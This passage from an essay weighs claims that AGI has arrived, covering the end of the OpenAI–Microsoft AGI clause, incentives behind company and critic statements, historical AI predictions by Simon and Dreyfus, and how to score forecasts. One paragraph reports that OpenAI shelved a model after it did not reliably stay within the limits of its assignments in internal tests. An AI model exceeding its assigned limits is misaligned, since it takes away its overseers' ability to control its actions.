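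The link ended on 27 April 2026. Under OpenAI's (2026) published terms, the payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the paper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the deal no longer includes a panel or requires OpenAI to announce AGI. According to The Decoder, the talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon. The companies seem to have dropped the clause as part of a commercial bargain, not because either had learned something new about the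 technology.

This history doesn't fit the simplest version of the critique. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI for nearly seven years but didn't. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed AGI had arrived only after a declaration would no longer affect the contract. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to hold back. An early declaration could have led to a lawsuit against the company that supplied its computing power, and after October 2025 OpenAI would have had to convince a panel. Once the clause ended, Brockman's remark committed OpenAI to nothing, and the company has other reasons to impress investors, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

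Microsoft's denials deserve the same caution, because the company stood to lose a lot if others disagreed. According to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AGI as the contract defined it would not arrive any time soon, and called self-declared AGI "benchmark hacking".

### How much a motive should count

A claim from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. If someone tells you that a new system meets an agreed definition of AGI, how far you should change your mind depends on how likely they would be to say so if it were false.

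| Who says the system is AGI | Chance of saying so if true | Chance of saying so if false | Your estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful outsider | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| An executive with shares in the company | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Someone who would say it anyway | 90% | 90% | 20% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show that an uninformative endorsement leaves your estimate unchanged at 20%. The executive's motive is a reason to ignore the claim, but not to believe the opposite. You then need evidence that does not depend on the executive's word.

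Some evidence comes from outside the companies. ARC Prize ran Astra on its own puzzle games, and independent programs checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This evidence isn't fully independent, because companies decide which outsiders get early access and what they may publish. Companies also sometimes report facts that don't help their sales, such as how often OpenAI's staff had to rescue its research agents.

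AI companies have also given up sales by holding back models. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. A company that only wanted to look powerful could have issued a warning and released the product anyway.

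Critics reply that warnings about AI also promote it. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk makes flawed systems look all-powerful and encourages governments to join an arms race. Lindsay (2025) writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that visions of paradise and apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies. He adds that established companies may support safety rules partly because the rules would hinder new competitors.

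Some warnings probably are promotion. But if launches, delays, boasts and warnings all count as promotion, nothing a company does could count against the theory. A better test is what a particular action costs the company and what it reveals to customers. A company can say that a future model might be dangerous at almost no cost, and the warning makes it sound impressive. Shelving a finished model because it doesn't follow its instructions costs revenue and reveals a defect. OpenAI's decision to do this is fairly good evidence that it was worried about the model, but only weak evidence about whether the model was generally intelligent.

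Several leaders had been backing away from the term "AGI", which is another difficulty for the critique. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he had "always disliked" it. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, described talk of AGI as marketing "hypnosis". Gizmodo explained the shift by saying that language models cannot reach AGI and that the companies had begun to realise it. Within months, though, Brockman and Huang were announcing that AGI had arrived. Critics could fairly respond that the label matters less than the promise, and that companies can make the same promise about "superintelligence".

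Critics also have interests. Hanna and Bender recommend their book, *The AI Con*, in their article. Yann LeCun co-founded a company that is building an alternative to language models. Academics who have argued for decades that a method cannot work have reputations to protect. The money at stake for these critics is tiny compared with OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which is a reason to discount their claims less, but the claims still need checking.

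### The enthusiasts' record

In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made three of the field's most famous predictions, which he expected to come true within ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer would be the world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem | a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 |
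| Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs | this has not happened |

Simon was right that machines would master chess, but it took 40 years instead of ten. His second prediction came true only if the Robbins conjecture was important enough, and at best it was decades late. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, in effect predicting AGI by 1985.

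In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British body that funded scientific research and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He stressed the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities grows much faster than the size of the problem. If a game offers 30 choices at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten turns, so a method that works on a small example may be far too slow for a realistic one. Britain then cut its support for AI research at most universities. American funders were cutting back too, and the rest of the decade became known as the first AI winter.

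A second boom followed in the 1980s. The US government spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared Japanese competition. The AI Now Institute says the programme failed on its own terms and is a warning for today, because it too relied on increasing computing power and data. That lesson is less clear than it sounds, because more computing power and data did eventually produce much better systems, though several decades later and with different methods. Simon's chess prediction came true in a similar way, decades late.

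Recent company forecasts have shorter deadlines. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by around the end of 2025. When that deadline passed, the best agent had completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the forecast failed on any ordinary reading. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work for days or weeks without supervision. His forecast cannot be proved wrong, because he said only that such a system could arrive by then. The mathematical results of 2026 make it look less far-fetched than it did, but the evidence on long assignments does not show that such a system exists.

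### The doubters' record

Hubert Dreyfus began attacking such optimism in 1965, and most AI researchers at the time treated him with contempt. He argued that human expertise rests on a practical sense of the situation that people can't write down as rules. He therefore expected programs that search through explicit symbols to do well on simplified problems and then stall. He was right about Simon's deadlines, and research on rule-based systems ran into many of the difficulties he described.

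Dreyfus did worse on chess. He had mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, and in 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher, arranged for him to play a program called Mac Hack, which beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had only said computers could not yet play decent chess, not that they never would. That is a fair defence of his wording, but his theory had led people to expect that good chess needed human intuition. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov mainly through rapid search, with no obvious need for intuition.

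In 2007 Dreyfus said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over". The breakthroughs in neural networks that led to today's systems began about five years later. Those networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by people, which were the target of his original argument. His warning about the first-step fallacy still applies to anyone who assumes that early success will continue, but it gives no way to tell which early successes will.

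Recent doubters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao, who is not hostile to AI, looked at some of the hardest problems in FrontierMath and said AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added an even harder set, on which the best system scored about 5%. Fourteen months later Astra scored 98% on a corrected version. AI systems also beat each of ARC-AGI's two later versions faster than the one before.

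The Forecasting Research Institute provides more systematic evidence. It collects predictions from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

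These errors are a reason not to treat expert caution as proof that progress will be slow, but they don't show that the same experts are too cautious about AGI. An expert who wrongly expects a test to remain unsolved for five years may still be right that an AI that passes it won't be able to do most jobs.

### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts complain that whatever machines master stops counting as intelligence. If critics change the test whenever a machine passes, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent. People once treated chess as a sign of deep thought, but after Deep Blue many called it mere calculation. People have since discounted conversation and professional exams in a similar way.

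The usual reply is that the old tests were poor proxies for general ability. As Chollet pointed out, skill at chess is a sign of it in people but not necessarily in a program. Deep Blue's victory showed this, and it was reasonable to change the test afterwards.

Both sides have a point, but a critic who changes the test after a machine passes it should be less confident about the next one. Suppose a critic predicts that machines cannot pass a test because it requires common sense, and a machine then passes. Either the machine has common sense or the test did not require it. The critic can accept either explanation, but was wrong about something in both cases. A critic who said beforehand that passing would prove little, as Chollet did about skill at games in 2019, has no reason to become less confident when a machine passes.

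A new test is also more convincing if its author can identify what the old one missed and sets the passing mark before seeing any results. A test of memory across sessions meets the first condition because exams don't measure that, but a demand for "real understanding" doesn't meet it if the critic never says what a system would have to do to show it.

Enthusiasts also change the definition of AGI, usually to one that is easier to meet. Many companies have dropped physical work from theirs, and Huang accepted creating a billion-dollar company as enough, even if the company didn't last. Narrowing the definition can be reasonable, since a system that did all office work would be enormously important. But a company that adopts an easier definition should not claim to have met the harder one.

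### What a fair score would need

The stories about Simon and Dreyfus are a poor sample of past predictions. People remember Simon's predictions because they were bold and he was famous. They rarely quote correct predictions of modest advances, such as a small improvement in speech recognition. Enthusiasts and doubters could each compile an impressive list of the other side's worst forecasts.

A fair comparison would collect every forecast from some source, such as all the papers at a conference, before checking the outcomes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala came closer to this than most when they gathered 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions disagreed widely and looked much like those of non-experts. Many placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. These results are a reason to distrust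 dates from both enthusiasts and doubters.

Each forecast also needs a deadline and a criterion that someone else could apply. Several well-known ones fall short.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Problem for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg (2011) | a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | people must agree on what counts as AGI |
| Dario Amodei (2024) | as early as 2026, or much later | no outcome would make it wrong |
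| Demis Hassabis (2025) | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" | it is unclear what a beginning would look like |
| Jon Lindsay (2025) | the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is "approximately zero" | AGI must beat people in every area of cognition, so one exception would be enough |

The *Brier score* for a probability forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scored 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Even good forecasters are sometimes badly wrong, so one question proves very little and the scores need to cover many.

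Past predictions also need a baseline. If someone had predicted every year from 1957 to 2015 that AGI would not arrive within ten years, all 59 forecasts would have been right by the end of 2025, by most definitions of AGI. Making them would have required no knowledge of AI, and their record would not help anyone predict when such a forecast would first be wrong. Doubters therefore deserve credit mainly for correctly predicting which abilities would come late, and enthusiasts for predicting which would come soon. Many such predictions can be tested against benchmarks and paid work, most of them within a year or two.
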